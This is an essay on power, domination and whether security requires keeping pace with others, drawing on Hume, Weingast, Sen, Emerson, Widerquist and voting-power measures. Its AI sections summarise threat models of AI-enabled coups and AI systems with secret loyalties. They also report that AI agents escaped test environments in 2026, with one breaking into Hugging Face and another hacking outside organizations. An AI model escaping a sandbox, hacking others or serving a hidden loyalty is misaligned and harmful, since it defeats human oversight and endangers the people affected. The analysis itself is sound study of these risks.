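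Pettit anticipates Locke's objection that an authority strong enough to restrain landlords could dominate both landlords and tenants. He therefore wants government to act through general laws that apply to lawmakers too, to divide power among several bodies, and to make basic laws hard for a majority to change. He also wants ordinary people to be able to contest official decisions. These conditions rule out Hobbes's sovereign, who answers to nobody.

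Still, somebody has to uphold these protections. Suppose nine of ten villagers could agree tomorrow to ignore the rights of the tenth. Dividing the village council into two chambers would not stop them if they controlled both. The tenth villager may be safe because the other nine would never do it, but that safety depends on what they want, and Pettit thinks a slave with a kind master is unfree because he depends on what his master wants. Pettit can reply that nine people who would need to organize and agree are less dangerous than one who can act on a whim. That is a good reason to prefer institutions to masters, though it makes freedom from domination a matter of degree.

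### Hume on why soldiers obey

Hobbes's chain of enforcers doesn't have to go up for ever if the people below the ruler can restrain him. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume found it surprising that a few people govern the many so easily. He reasoned that force is always on the side of the governed, so "the governors have nothing to support them but opinion".

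Hume distinguishes three opinions that support a government. People think government in general, and the one they have, is useful to them. They think certain people have a right to rule, often just because the same institutions have ruled for a long time. And they think people have a right to their property. He treats fear as secondary. A tyrant can physically hurt only the few people near him, so anyone else who fears him must believe that others will carry out his orders. Field found a similar idea in *Leviathan*'s account of the sovereign.

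Under Hume's principle, however, a ruler needs willing support from somebody, not necessarily from the whole population. In Hume's own examples, the sultan of Egypt and the Roman emperor might drive their "harmless subjects, like brute beasts", but had to lead their elite soldiers "like men, by their opinion". The sultan's need for support therefore protected Egyptian peasants only if the soldiers cared what happened to them.

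Hume also denied that power simply follows wealth. He thought a government could last for ages while a rich class had no share of power, because nobody would accept that class's claim to rule. But if the constitution gave the class even a small share, it could easily stretch its authority until its power matched its property, as the House of Commons had done in England. So rules can keep the rich from ruling for a long time, but less reliably once the rich have a recognized place in government.

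### A game of limits on rulers

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) explains why tyrants can last even if everyone would be better off resisting them. It uses a game in which citizens have to coordinate to protect their rights.

The game has three players, a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler can stay in power with the support of either group, but not if both oppose him. He first decides whether to violate the citizens' rights, for example by seizing property. The groups then decide at the same time whether to acquiesce or to challenge him. A group loses something by challenging him, and the challenge succeeds only if both groups join it.

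In this example with invented numbers, two groups, A and B, each have ten sacks of grain, and the ruler seizes three from each. A group that challenges him loses one sack. If both challenge him, he loses power and they recover the grain he seized. Each cell below shows how many sacks A and B end up with, in that order.

| After the ruler seizes grain | B acquiesces | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **A acquiesces** | 7 and 7 | 7 and 6 |
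| **A challenges** | 6 and 7 | 9 and 9 |

If A expects B to challenge, A should challenge too, since nine sacks are better than seven. If A expects B to acquiesce, A should also acquiesce, because challenging alone would leave it with six. B faces the same choice, so the game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the groups would resist together, so the ruler leaves their grain alone. In the other, they would submit, so he takes it.

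Nobody is stronger or richer in the good equilibrium than in the bad one when the ruler decides. The equilibria differ in what each group expects the other to do. The farmers who were each afraid to be the first to complain about the keeper of the sluice gates were in the bad equilibrium.

The groups also have to agree on what counts as a violation. Suppose the ruler imposes a new tax that A considers theft and B considers lawful. A knows that B will not join a challenge, so A will not start one. The ruler can therefore do anything the groups disagree about. Weingast thinks a constitution or a pact between leaders can solve this problem by drawing one line that both groups recognize. Each group also has to know that the other would act if the ruler crossed it.

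A clever ruler will try to divide them. Suppose he takes three sacks from A and gives one to B. B then has eleven sacks if it stands aside and nine if it helps A overthrow him. In a single round, B does better to stand aside, so A has to submit.

B may still defend A if the groups expect the situation to recur. Suppose that after B's betrayal neither group would help the other, so the ruler could take three sacks from each every year. Compared with defending A and keeping all ten sacks in later years, B would gain two sacks this year and lose three every year after. But if B trusted the ruler to leave its own grain alone and keep giving it one of A's sacks each year, B would gain from betraying A every year. This is why Weingast says the problem has asymmetries that citizens find hard to resolve without some shared device.

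His main historical example is seventeenth-century England. The Tories, who mostly supported the crown, stood by while the king attacked the rights of their opponents, the Whigs. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and the two parties joined to remove him in 1688. Afterwards they wrote a list of things kings must not do. The list mattered because both parties agreed to it and each had learned what happened when it let the king attack the other.

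In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) criticize social scientists who equate law with a stable government able to enforce its own rules. They give more weight to ordinary people's willingness to punish offenders, which depends on everyone knowing what others will treat as an offence.

### Whose strength the comparison now concerns

In Weingast's game, a person can be safe without being strong. A widow in group A may have no power of her own and still keep her grain, because the two groups would resist the ruler together. The security of weak people depends on how powerful the group that can enforce the rules is relative to those who might break them, and on whether that group would act.

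A group that can restrain a ruler may protect only its own members. Anyone outside groups A and B has no move in the game, and the two groups may agree to let the ruler do as he likes to outsiders. The slave states of the American South had constitutions, courts and elections. Free citizens could use them to restrain officials, and also used them to return slaves to their owners. Coordination among the powerful made slaves less safe because the powerful had agreed on the right to own them.

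The enforcing group also has to stay strong. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018), in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, model a continuing competition between a state, run by a ruler or an elite, and a civil society of ordinary citizens. Both can invest in becoming stronger. The state stays weak if society starts out much stronger, and becomes despotic if it starts out much stronger than society. If they are more evenly matched, each has reason to keep up with the other, and both become very capable. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that these states develop more capacity than despotic ones.

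This supports the view that institutions can protect people, but it also shows that the protection requires ongoing effort from citizens. While the widow can ignore the boxer's weightlifting, on this model citizens as a whole stay safe partly by continuing to organize and invest as their government grows stronger.

### Soldiers and staff who cannot refuse

Hume and Weingast both assume that a ruler needs people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need. Even dictators have relied on soldiers to fight, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them could refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. AI systems that could do these people's work might obey whoever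 controlled them.

They describe three dangers. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build AI could give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep after a government or army adopted it. And a few people inside a company or government could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack their opponents or develop weapons.

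Someone plotting a coup might not need to automate a whole army. Davidson and his co-authors observe that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. A modest number of armed robots could be enough if human soldiers hesitated to fight them.

In Weingast's game, the change removes the good equilibrium. Suppose the ruler can stay in power even if both groups oppose him. A group that challenges him ends up with six sacks whatever the other group does, while a group that acquiesces keeps seven. Both should therefore submit, however well they understand their constitution and however much they trust each other. They still have as much grain and as many people as they had when they could have overthrown him.

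This argument is about what AI could make possible, and nobody has yet carried out such a coup. It also depends on how people build and command the machines. Davidson and his co-authors recommend AI systems that refuse to help with coups, military systems that follow the law, independent inspections for secret loyalties, and rules that stop any one person from controlling the most capable systems. If these safeguards worked, automation could strengthen the check, because a robot that reliably refused illegal orders would be safer than a frightened conscript who obeys them.

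But somebody has to decide what the robot treats as an illegal order, and make sure nobody changes that definition later. A parliament might do this while its army and police still consist of people who would enforce its decision. Imposing the same decision on a ruler who already commanded the robots would be much harder. On this argument, the best time to build protections is before automation can replace soldiers and officials.

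### Enforcement against AI developers today

For now, AI companies answer to human officials, most clearly under the European Union's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2026. Companies whose models may pose large-scale risks must address dangers including cyberattacks and loss of human control.

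*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the office can use in turn. It can demand documents from a company. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the company to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for refusing to provide information.

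Unlike a fixed fine, a fine set as a share of turnover grows with the company, so the company can't make it trivial just by getting richer. At 3%, a company with a turnover of €1 billion risks a fine of €30 million, and if its turnover grows a hundredfold, so does the possible fine. The company might still break a rule if it expected to gain more than 3% of its turnover by doing so.

The number of inspectors does not grow automatically in the same way. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a report by the organization Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

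The office had an early occasion to use its powers in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. The OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and the Anthropic model hacked three outside organizations. By late August the Commission had formally demanded information from leading developers for the first time, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their safety practices").

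*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

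These events show that officials who could never build a leading AI model can make the companies that do answer questions. The officials don't need to match the companies' computing power, just as a traffic officer doesn't need a faster car than the drivers she fines. The companies want to sell to Europeans, and their employees have to live under some country's courts and police.

They don't yet show that the Commission can stop a company from doing something dangerous. It has not fined either company over the incidents or ordered either to change a model. The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt this. If these lawyers are right, the Act applies to what companies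 sell but not to what they do with a model beforehand.

The Commission's strongest penalty, making a company withdraw its best model, would also take that model away from European businesses, including any that use it to defend their computers. The penalty would be less of a threat to a company that needed little from Europe, and Europeans who depended heavily on the company's model would have more reason to oppose it.

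None of this refutes Davidson and his co-authors, who warn about a time when controllers no longer need people to carry out their orders. The Commission's enforcement still relies on such people. Its AI Office has opened a channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations in confidence. If a company replaced most of its staff with AI systems that kept its secrets, few people would know enough to report anything.

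## Whether a fixed goal can require means that keep pace with others

A goal can stay the same while the means needed to reach it grow. Hobbes's moderate person only wants to keep what she has, yet Hobbes advises her to go on gaining power. This sounds odd if power is an ability, since someone who can already do what she wants seems to need no more of it, but she may need more power later to do the same things. The economist Amartya Sen explained how this happens in an argument about poverty, much of which also applies to safety.

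### Sen and the linen shirt

*Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen, 1983) starts from a dispute over how to measure poverty in rich countries. A 1951 survey of the English city of York found less than 3% of working-class people in poverty, down from 31% in 1936 by the same standard. The British sociologist Peter Townsend thought people's needs change as their society does. Using a more generous poverty line, he found that as many as one in seven people in Britain were poor in 1960.

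Sen agrees that the old standards were too low, but he denies that being poor just means having less than others. A man who can buy only one Cadillac a day isn't poor because his neighbours can buy two. In the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45, starvation was so widespread that a measure of the gap between the poorest and everyone else might not have detected it.

Sen distinguishes between achieving less than others and achieving less in absolute terms because one has fallen behind them. His main example comes from Adam Smith, who observed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that in the Europe of his own day a respectable day labourer "would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt". The labourer wants to avoid shame altogether, not just to be less ashamed than other people. A Roman labourer could presumably do that without linen, but the labourer of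 Smith's day needs a linen shirt because other people have them.

Sen distinguishes capabilities, which are what a person is able to do or be, from the goods that make them possible. A bicycle is a good, and being able to get around is a capability. Someone who can't ride may own a bicycle and still be unable to get around. Sen argues that poverty is absolute in terms of capabilities but often relative in terms of goods. In a country where most families own cars, for example, the buses may be so poor that a family without a car can't get around, though it could have in a poorer country. The amount of food a person needs depends much less on what other people have.

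Townsend replied in *A sociological approach to the measurement of poverty* (1985). According to dos Santos (2017), in *Poverty as Lack of Capabilities*, Townsend insisted that society creates people's needs, and even their capabilities in Sen's sense. He also worried that Sen's emphasis on hunger would encourage harsh governments to provide only subsistence rations. Sen answered that "absolute" meant judging people by whether they reach a certain minimum, whatever others have. He accepted that this minimum could vary over time and between societies, and that it need not concern only food.

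After this concession, Sen and Townsend seem closer than their tone suggests. Townsend was right that a society can change what its members need to be able to do, and not only what they must buy to do it. But everyone could still reach Sen's minimum at the same time, even if some were much richer than others. That would be impossible if poverty were simply a matter of having less than others, a cruder view that Sen did not attribute to Townsend.

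### From shame to safety

Not being coerced is an absolute goal in Sen's sense. Everyone could achieve it at once, but the means a person needs depend on the means of those who might coerce them, as they did for the woman whose house a man wanted to take.

If one unit of defence offsets ten units of attack, for example, the unequal growth raises what the recipients need to hold off the controllers from 8 units to 800. They have only 200, so they can no longer achieve the same goal, even with ten times the means they had before.

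The comparison with the shirt is imperfect, because shame and danger come from different people. A labourer can avoid shame by dressing as well as the ordinary people around him, so if the controllers all wore silk, recipients who lived among other recipients could probably still wear linen without embarrassment. But what recipients need to be safe depends on the strongest party that might attack them, even if everyone they know is just as poorly defended.

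A shared loss also affects the two kinds of need differently. If the controllers and recipients both lost nine-tenths of what they had, the recipients would need 80 units of defence instead of 800, but they would need as much food as before. Sen makes a similar point about the Dutch, who did not need less when the whole country became poor.

### Dependence as the source of power

So far this supports the claim that people need to keep pace with others. The best case on the other side comes from the idea that one person has power over another only if the other needs something from them. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962), the American sociologist Richard Emerson puts this in an equation:

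Pab = Dba

Here Pab is A's power over B, meaning the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and Dba is B's dependence on A. B's dependence increases with how much B wants what A can provide and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere.

Emerson illustrates this with two children who have only each other to play with. They take turns choosing games. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them, A, but not the other, B. A now needs B less, and Emerson expects A to gradually start getting her way, although she is no stronger or richer than before. B could restore the balance by losing interest in playing, finding another friend, making A value her company more, or joining forces with the newcomer.

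Wealth has no place in the general theory, because something that gives a person power in one relationship may be useless in another. But wealth can reduce dependence. Suppose a cleaner inherits enough to live on for the rest of her life. She no longer needs her employer's wages, so he loses most of his power over her. If his fortune later grows a hundredfold, she still won't need his wages, so her inheritance will protect her from him even as it falls further behind his fortune.

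But the cleaner's independence doesn't give her power over her employer. By the same equation, she has power over him only to the extent that he depends on her, and he may be able to replace her in an afternoon. Emerson rejects the idea, found in Hobbes's early book, that equal powers cancel out. Two close friends have a lot of power over each other because each would hate to lose the other. If both come to need the friendship less, both lose power. In the same way, recipients and controllers who could each manage without the other would have little power over each other, and the recipients would have no say in what the controllers did next.

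Emerson's equation also covers force, but wealth helps much less there. A woman with a robber's gun at her head depends on him for her life, which she wants very much and can't get from anyone else. The robber creates this need himself, whereas the employer had power only while the cleaner lacked something. A full larder at home doesn't reduce the woman's dependence. She would need a way to escape or fight back, and whether it works may depend on how well armed the robber is.

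### Widerquist and the power to say no

The political theorist Karl Widerquist has developed the case of the cleaner into a theory of freedom. He argues in *Freedom as the Power to Say No* (2013) that people who can meet their basic needs only by working for someone else are "effectively forced laborers". His remedy is a basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone.

In an earlier thesis, *Property and the Power to Say No* (2006), Widerquist borrows characters from the American television comedy *Gilligan's Island*. The rich Mr. Howell owns everything on his side of the island except a hole in the ground. Gilligan has a legal right to refuse to work for him, but then he has to stay in the hole, where there is nothing to eat, so he does whatever Mr. Howell wants. Widerquist then imagines ten Mr. Howells, none of whom offers better terms than the first. Gilligan can now choose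 which master to serve, but he still has to serve one of them. In Emerson's terms, he depends less on each Mr. Howell but just as much on all ten together.

Widerquist argues that to be free, Gilligan needs an alternative to working that isn't "thoroughly bad in an absolute sense". Such an alternative takes only a minimum of resources, and the power to say no doesn't entitle him to more. If Gilligan had a vegetable garden and a hut, he could turn Mr. Howell down no matter how rich Mr. Howell became.

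Widerquist admits that nobody can say exactly where the minimum lies, but thinks it should be safely above what people need to survive. He cites Sharif's research on families in poor countries, which found that when wages fell below a certain point, whole families, including the children, gave up rest to work longer hours. These families may be able to survive, but they can't afford to turn down work. Widerquist wants an income high enough that people have money left for their own plans once they have food, housing and medical care.

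The minimum is fixed in goods, but not necessarily in money. Widerquist notes that if New York gave one homeless person enough of Manhattan for a subsistence farm, it would make her a multimillionaire. He uses this to argue for giving people cash instead of land, but it also shows how other people's wealth can raise the cost of independence. If controllers buy up a town as holiday homes, recipients who could afford to refuse work last year may have to accept it this year to pay the rent. Sen's example of the car applies too, since a person may need one to live decently without a job if the nearest shop is ten miles away. The basic income should therefore rise with the cost of a decent life, which may grow much more slowly than the richest people's fortunes.

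Widerquist also argues for a larger payment, because he thinks people with property owe compensation to those without it, who have to keep off land they could otherwise use. This might justify the highest income a society can sustain. But this argument is about fairness, and a person could have the power to refuse a job without receiving that much.

An income can't protect people from force, or from losing the income itself if they depend on someone else to pay it. Gilligan's garden lets him reject Mr. Howell's offer, but Mr. Howell could still send ten men to dig up the garden.

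### Whether an offer is a form of power

The philosopher Adam Lovett thinks the rich have power over other people even if those people have enough to live on. In *Wealth, Power, and Equality* (Lovett, 2025), he argues that relationships like that between master and slave are objectionable because one side has much more power than the other, and that any gap in wealth creates a milder relationship of the same kind. A billionaire can pay people to be his bodyguards or assistants, and so can affect what they do and how well their lives go. Lovett thinks power must be the ability to affect one or both of these.

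Lovett argues that an offer of money can be an exercise of power even though it only gives people something they didn't have before. This answers the objection that perhaps only the ability to make someone worse off should count as power. In Lovett's example, a patient will die of a rare disease without regular treatment. A doctor discovers a cure and will provide it only if the patient becomes his servant. The doctor hasn't made the patient worse off, because the patient would have died anyway, but he clearly has an objectionable kind of power over the patient.

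Lovett also considers several cases in which unequal power seems harmless. He argues that parents don't wrong their children by having power over them, because young children can't yet reason well about their own lives. Adult students and patients accept the power of teachers and doctors, and can withdraw their consent. But most people never agreed to let anyone become a billionaire. Elected representatives have less power than they seem to, since using it badly can cost them their seats. Persuasion is harder for him to explain. He thinks a speaker who could talk someone into anything would have objectionable power over that person, but few people are so much more persuasive than others.

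He concludes from this that only complete equality of wealth would solve the problem. Even a person of modest means has some power over a slightly poorer neighbour, because she can pay him to do things. He supports very high taxes on wealth, and would take money from the richest even if nobody else could receive it, because the richest would then have less power. He thinks societies can largely stop the rich from buying political influence, for instance by banning donations, but that the ability to pay people is part of owning money.

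### Whether offers lose their force

The patient in Lovett's story is very far from having plenty, since the patient will die without the cure and can get it from only one doctor. By Emerson's equation, that doctor has enormous power over the patient, but would have much less if a second doctor sold the same cure at an ordinary price. To see whether wealth gives people power by letting them make offers, we need a case in which the other person can comfortably refuse.

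Suppose one recipient has 20 units of wealth, one controller has 80, and the controller wants the recipient to spend a year as his butler. Suppose also that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to the recipient, and that it would take a doubling to make up for how much he would hate the job. The controller then has to pay him 20 units.

| Recipient and controller | Price of the year's service | Share of the controller's wealth |
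|---|---|---|
| 20 and 80 (at the start) | 20 | 25% |
| 200 and 80 (only the recipient grows) | 200 | More than he has |
| 200 and 800 (both grow tenfold) | 200 | 25% |
| 200 and 8,000 (unequal growth) | 200 | 2.5% |

So a given sum influences people less as they get richer, but if the controller's wealth grows faster than theirs, he can more easily afford a sum that still works. This supports Lovett's view that what someone must give up to use their influence affects how much power they have. The result depends on the assumption about doublings, and some well-off people would not work as butlers for any amount of money. But as long as enough money would persuade most people, the rich will find it easier to get others to do what they want as their lead grows.

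Still, the recipient with 200 units is in a much safer position than the patient. Lovett is right that power doesn't always involve making someone worse off, but the story of the doctor doesn't show that every attractive offer is objectionable. Widerquist's test better explains the difference between the two cases. The patient is at the doctor's mercy because the alternative to accepting is death, but the recipient is not at the controller's mercy because he can turn down the job and live as comfortably as before. By this test, people could escape the worst of the problem without equal wealth.

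Lovett could reply that the controller still has an unequal say in how other people spend their lives. This is true, and if a few controllers can hire nearly anyone they like, they will have a large effect on which work gets done. But their influence depends on people continuing to prefer the money, and anyone they try to hire can refuse without disaster, so it seems an exaggeration to call this a mild form of slavery.

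Offers are more dangerous to people who aren't party to them than to those who receive them. A man who won't sell his house can turn down a controller's money, but he can't make his neighbours turn it down. The controller might pay one of them to threaten him or an official to condemn the building. The controller might also legally hire the village's only doctor as a private physician. The man's wealth lets him refuse the controller's offers, but does little to stop the controller from buying other people's help.

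For some of these cases, Lovett's treatment of physical strength suggests a remedy short of equality. He accepts that good policing leaves a strong neighbour with little power over a weak one, as with the boxer and the widow. A society could likewise punish people who hire thugs or bribe officials. Lovett objects that stopping the rich from paying for any services would amount to taking away their money, but the law doesn't have to go that far to stop them from paying for violence.

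### Which goals a fixed amount can secure

Goals that seem equally modest can therefore require very different things.

| Goal | What it takes | What happens as others get richer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a job | An acceptable life without it | Usually little, unless they drive up the cost of living |
| Appearing in public without shame | What ordinary people in the community have | It may take more, as customs change |
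| Getting a cure that only one person can make | That person's agreement, or another supplier | A richer buyer may outbid the patient |
| Resisting seizure | Defences or protectors that the attacker can't overcome | It often takes more, if the attacker is among those getting richer |

The last row has exceptions, such as a nuclear deterrent that is sure to get through. So does the first, since a person can't refuse a job if someone can force her to do it. The two goals usually differ in whether the other party needs the person's agreement. An employer who wants a willing worker has to offer her something she prefers to her alternative, while a thief can take what she has without her consent.

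People may still disagree about where a particular goal belongs. Suppose a farmer with a comfortable income wants to keep her land, and a mining company next door is growing fast. She may be safe if the company can get the land only by buying it, but she may not be if it can drain her well or keep suing her until she runs out of money.

Researchers could test this by comparing farmers who have similar incomes but whose neighbouring companies differ in wealth. If those beside the richest companies keep their farms just as often, a fixed income is probably enough. If they lose their farms more often, researchers would need to know how, because a farmer who took a high price and bought a better farm elsewhere was never in danger. They should therefore look most closely at the farmers who refused to sell, and at whether they still had water and a farm five years later. They would also have to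 check that the companies hadn't chosen places where farmers were easy to push out.

Even then, the farmers may have kept their land only because no company wanted it badly enough to take it. Evidence that companies had tried to take land and failed would be more reassuring, especially if some were as rich as the company next door is likely to become.

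## Whether power should be measured as shares or as amounts

Researchers comparing those farms could record wealth as amounts, such as £200,000 for a farmer and £8 million for the company next door, or as shares of the total, about 2.4% and 97.6%. Shares always add up to 100%, so when one party's share rises, someone else's has to fall. Anyone who measures power in shares will therefore find that it is zero-sum, whatever has happened to the farms.

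Shares also hide changes that affect everyone equally. If a drought halved the wealth of every farmer and company, all the shares would stay the same, so by this measure nobody would have lost power.

### Measuring the power of countries

The most widely used measure of national power consists entirely of shares. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey described the data behind it in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War* (1972), and it later became known as the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. The current version, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers the years from 1816 to 2022. It has six components: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. A state's score is its average share of the world total:

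CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

where each s is the state's share of one component. A state with 10% of the world's soldiers and military spending, 20% of its energy use and steel, and 5% of its total and urban population would score 70/6, or about 11.7%.

Each year's scores add up to one, so the total was the same in 1816 as in 2022, even though states could do far more to help or kill people in 2022.

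A typing error shows how the scores depend on one another. An early version of the data listed about fifteen times too many soldiers for Russia in 2000. When Correlates of War corrected this, Russia's score fell from 0.11 to 0.05. The correction must also have raised the scores of other states with armies, even though their own troop numbers had not changed.

Singer, Bremer and Stuckey wanted to know whether major powers fight more when a few of them hold most of the capability. Shares suited that question because they show how concentrated capability is. The study found roughly opposite patterns in two centuries, with less war in the nineteenth when capability was more evenly spread, and less in the twentieth when it was more concentrated. But the index can't show whether all states have become more powerful, because their shares always add up to the same total.

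The American political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that CINC and GDP, the value of everything a country produces, both exaggerate the power of poor countries with many people. A large population can produce a lot, but it also has to eat, and the government has to police and defend it. Beckley wanted to measure what is left after these costs. As a rough substitute, he multiplied GDP by GDP per person.

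Suppose two countries each have a GDP of 1,000, but the first has 100 people and the second has 10. Beckley's measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per capita, gives the first country 1,000 × 10, or 10,000, and the second 1,000 × 100, or 100,000. If the first country gained people without producing more, its score on this measure would fall, but its CINC score would rise because two of the six CINC components count people.

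Beckley tested the measure on four long rivalries: Britain and China from 1839 to 1911, Japan and China from 1874 to 1945, Germany and Russia from 1891 to 1917, and the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. In all four, it favours the country that generally came out on top. It favours Britain over China, although China's economy was much larger when Britain defeated it in the First Opium War. CINC, by contrast, puts the Soviet Union ahead of the United States for most of the 1970s and 1980s, shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed.

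The outcomes of these rivalries were already known, so it isn't very surprising that a formula fits them. Beckley's wider test, on wars and disputes over about two centuries, is better evidence. His measure predicted the winner more often than CINC or GDP did in that test too, but it was far from always right and, like the other two, would have predicted that the United States would beat North Vietnam.

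Beckley's measure is an amount, so every country's score can rise at once. If output per person doubled everywhere and populations stayed the same, every score would quadruple. But a score means little by itself, since its unit is something like dollars squared per person. Beckley uses the scores to see which of two countries is ahead, and converting them to shares of the world total wouldn't change the answer. So his measure probably predicts better because of what it counts, and its success doesn't show that amounts are better than shares. Someone can measure power in amounts and still think that wars depend on relative strength.

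### Three shareholders

It is hard to say how a country's steel or soldiers turn into power over a particular outcome. It is much easier with votes, because the voting rule is written down. Suppose a company has three shareholders. Ruth has 50 votes, Sam has 49 and Tom has 1, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass.

In 1954 the American game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed measuring a voter's power as the chance of being pivotal when voters join a motion's supporters one at a time, in random order. The pivotal voter is the one who brings the total up to the required number. Ruth, Sam and Tom can join in six orders. If Ruth joins first, the next voter is pivotal, which is Sam in one order and Tom in another. Ruth is pivotal in the other four orders, so her power is 4/6, and Sam and Tom have 1/6 each.

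The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a different measure in 1965, which the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose had anticipated in 1946. It is the probability that a person's vote would decide the result if each of the others were equally likely to vote yes or no. Sam and Tom can vote in four combinations, and Ruth decides the result in all but the one where both vote no, so her power is 3/4. Sam decides only when Ruth votes yes and Tom votes no, and Tom decides only when Ruth votes yes and Sam votes no, so each has a power of 1/4.

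By either measure, Sam's 49 votes give him no more power than Tom's single vote gives Tom, because Ruth can win a vote with either of them and they can't pass anything without her. If Sam sold Ruth one share, or 1% of the total, she would have 51 votes and would no longer need either of them. Sam and Tom would then both have no power, even though Tom had sold nothing.

Something like this happened in the European Economic Community. From 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council of Ministers, Belgium and the Netherlands had two, and Luxembourg had one. Many decisions needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could decide such a vote only if the others had exactly 11 in favour, which was impossible because they all had even numbers of votes. When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Luxembourg received 2 votes out of 58, and a decision needed 41. Its share of the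 votes fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but it could now decide a result, for example when three countries with ten votes and two with five were in favour. (When a decision had to be unanimous, it had had a veto all along.)

### Why the total can change

Shapley and Shubik's numbers always add up to one, because exactly one voter is pivotal in each order. Banzhaf's add up to 5/4 for Ruth, Sam and Tom, and the total changes with the voting rule. The three friends who shared a boat had more total power, in Banzhaf's sense, under majority rule than under a captain. If they required unanimity, each friend could decide only when both of the others said yes, which happens a quarter of the time.

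| Rule for three friends | Shapley–Shubik, each friend | Banzhaf, each friend | Banzhaf, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain decides | 1 for the captain, 0 for the others | 1 for the captain, 0 for the others | 1 |
| Majority | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Unanimity | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Moving from unanimity to majority rule would increase all three friends' power by Banzhaf's measure but leave it unchanged by Shapley and Shubik's. Some people divide each Banzhaf number by the total so that the results add up to one. This is convenient for comparing voters under one rule, but each friend then gets 1/3 under both majority and unanimity, so the gain no longer shows.

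Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover explain in *The Measurement of Voting Power* (1998) why both kinds of measure can be reasonable. They distinguish a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes from the share of a fixed prize that a voter can expect to win. If three councillors vote on whether to ban cars from the high street, a different voting rule might give all of them more influence over the result. But if they are dividing £90,000 among their wards, an extra £1,000 for one ward leaves £1,000 less for the other two combined.

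Felsenthal and Machover think Banzhaf's approach measures influence, while Shapley and Shubik's applies to the division of a prize. Power over the £90,000 has a fixed total because the money does. A contest function also has a fixed total, because the two sides' chances of winning must add up to one. It doesn't follow from such cases that influence in general has a fixed total.

Banzhaf's measure is also an incomplete guide to influence. It treats every combination of votes as equally likely, so it gives the third friend a power of 1/2 under majority rule even if the other two always agree and never need her vote. It also gives little weight to a veto. In 1971 the American sociologist James Coleman separated the power to prevent a decision from the power to bring one about. He measured a voter's power to prevent as the proportion of the combinations passing a motion in which she could defeat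 it by switching to no. For each of the three friends this is 1/2 under majority rule and 1 under unanimity. Someone who mainly wants to keep her house is better off if the others need a unanimous vote to take it, though by Banzhaf's measure that rule halves her power.

### Who has AI computing power

People often compare countries or companies in AI by their computing power, because developers need many specialized chips to train and run advanced models. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks these chips. The American share is growing. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The US alone has over 70% of global AI computing power, and is quickly widening its lead over China") that 78% of the computing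 power added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States. China's share is higher, about 18%, if we count chips instead of computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models.

Ownership is also concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google holds around 25% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of that comes from chips it designed. These American companies also build data centres in other countries, so the 71% they own is not the same set of chips as the 72% located in the United States.

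Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's total AI computing power is equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If it grew at that rate between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the computing power held by everyone outside the five companies grew to about six times what it had been, even as their share fell from 37% to 29%. Their position is much like that of the recipients in the earlier example, though they have fallen behind more slowly.

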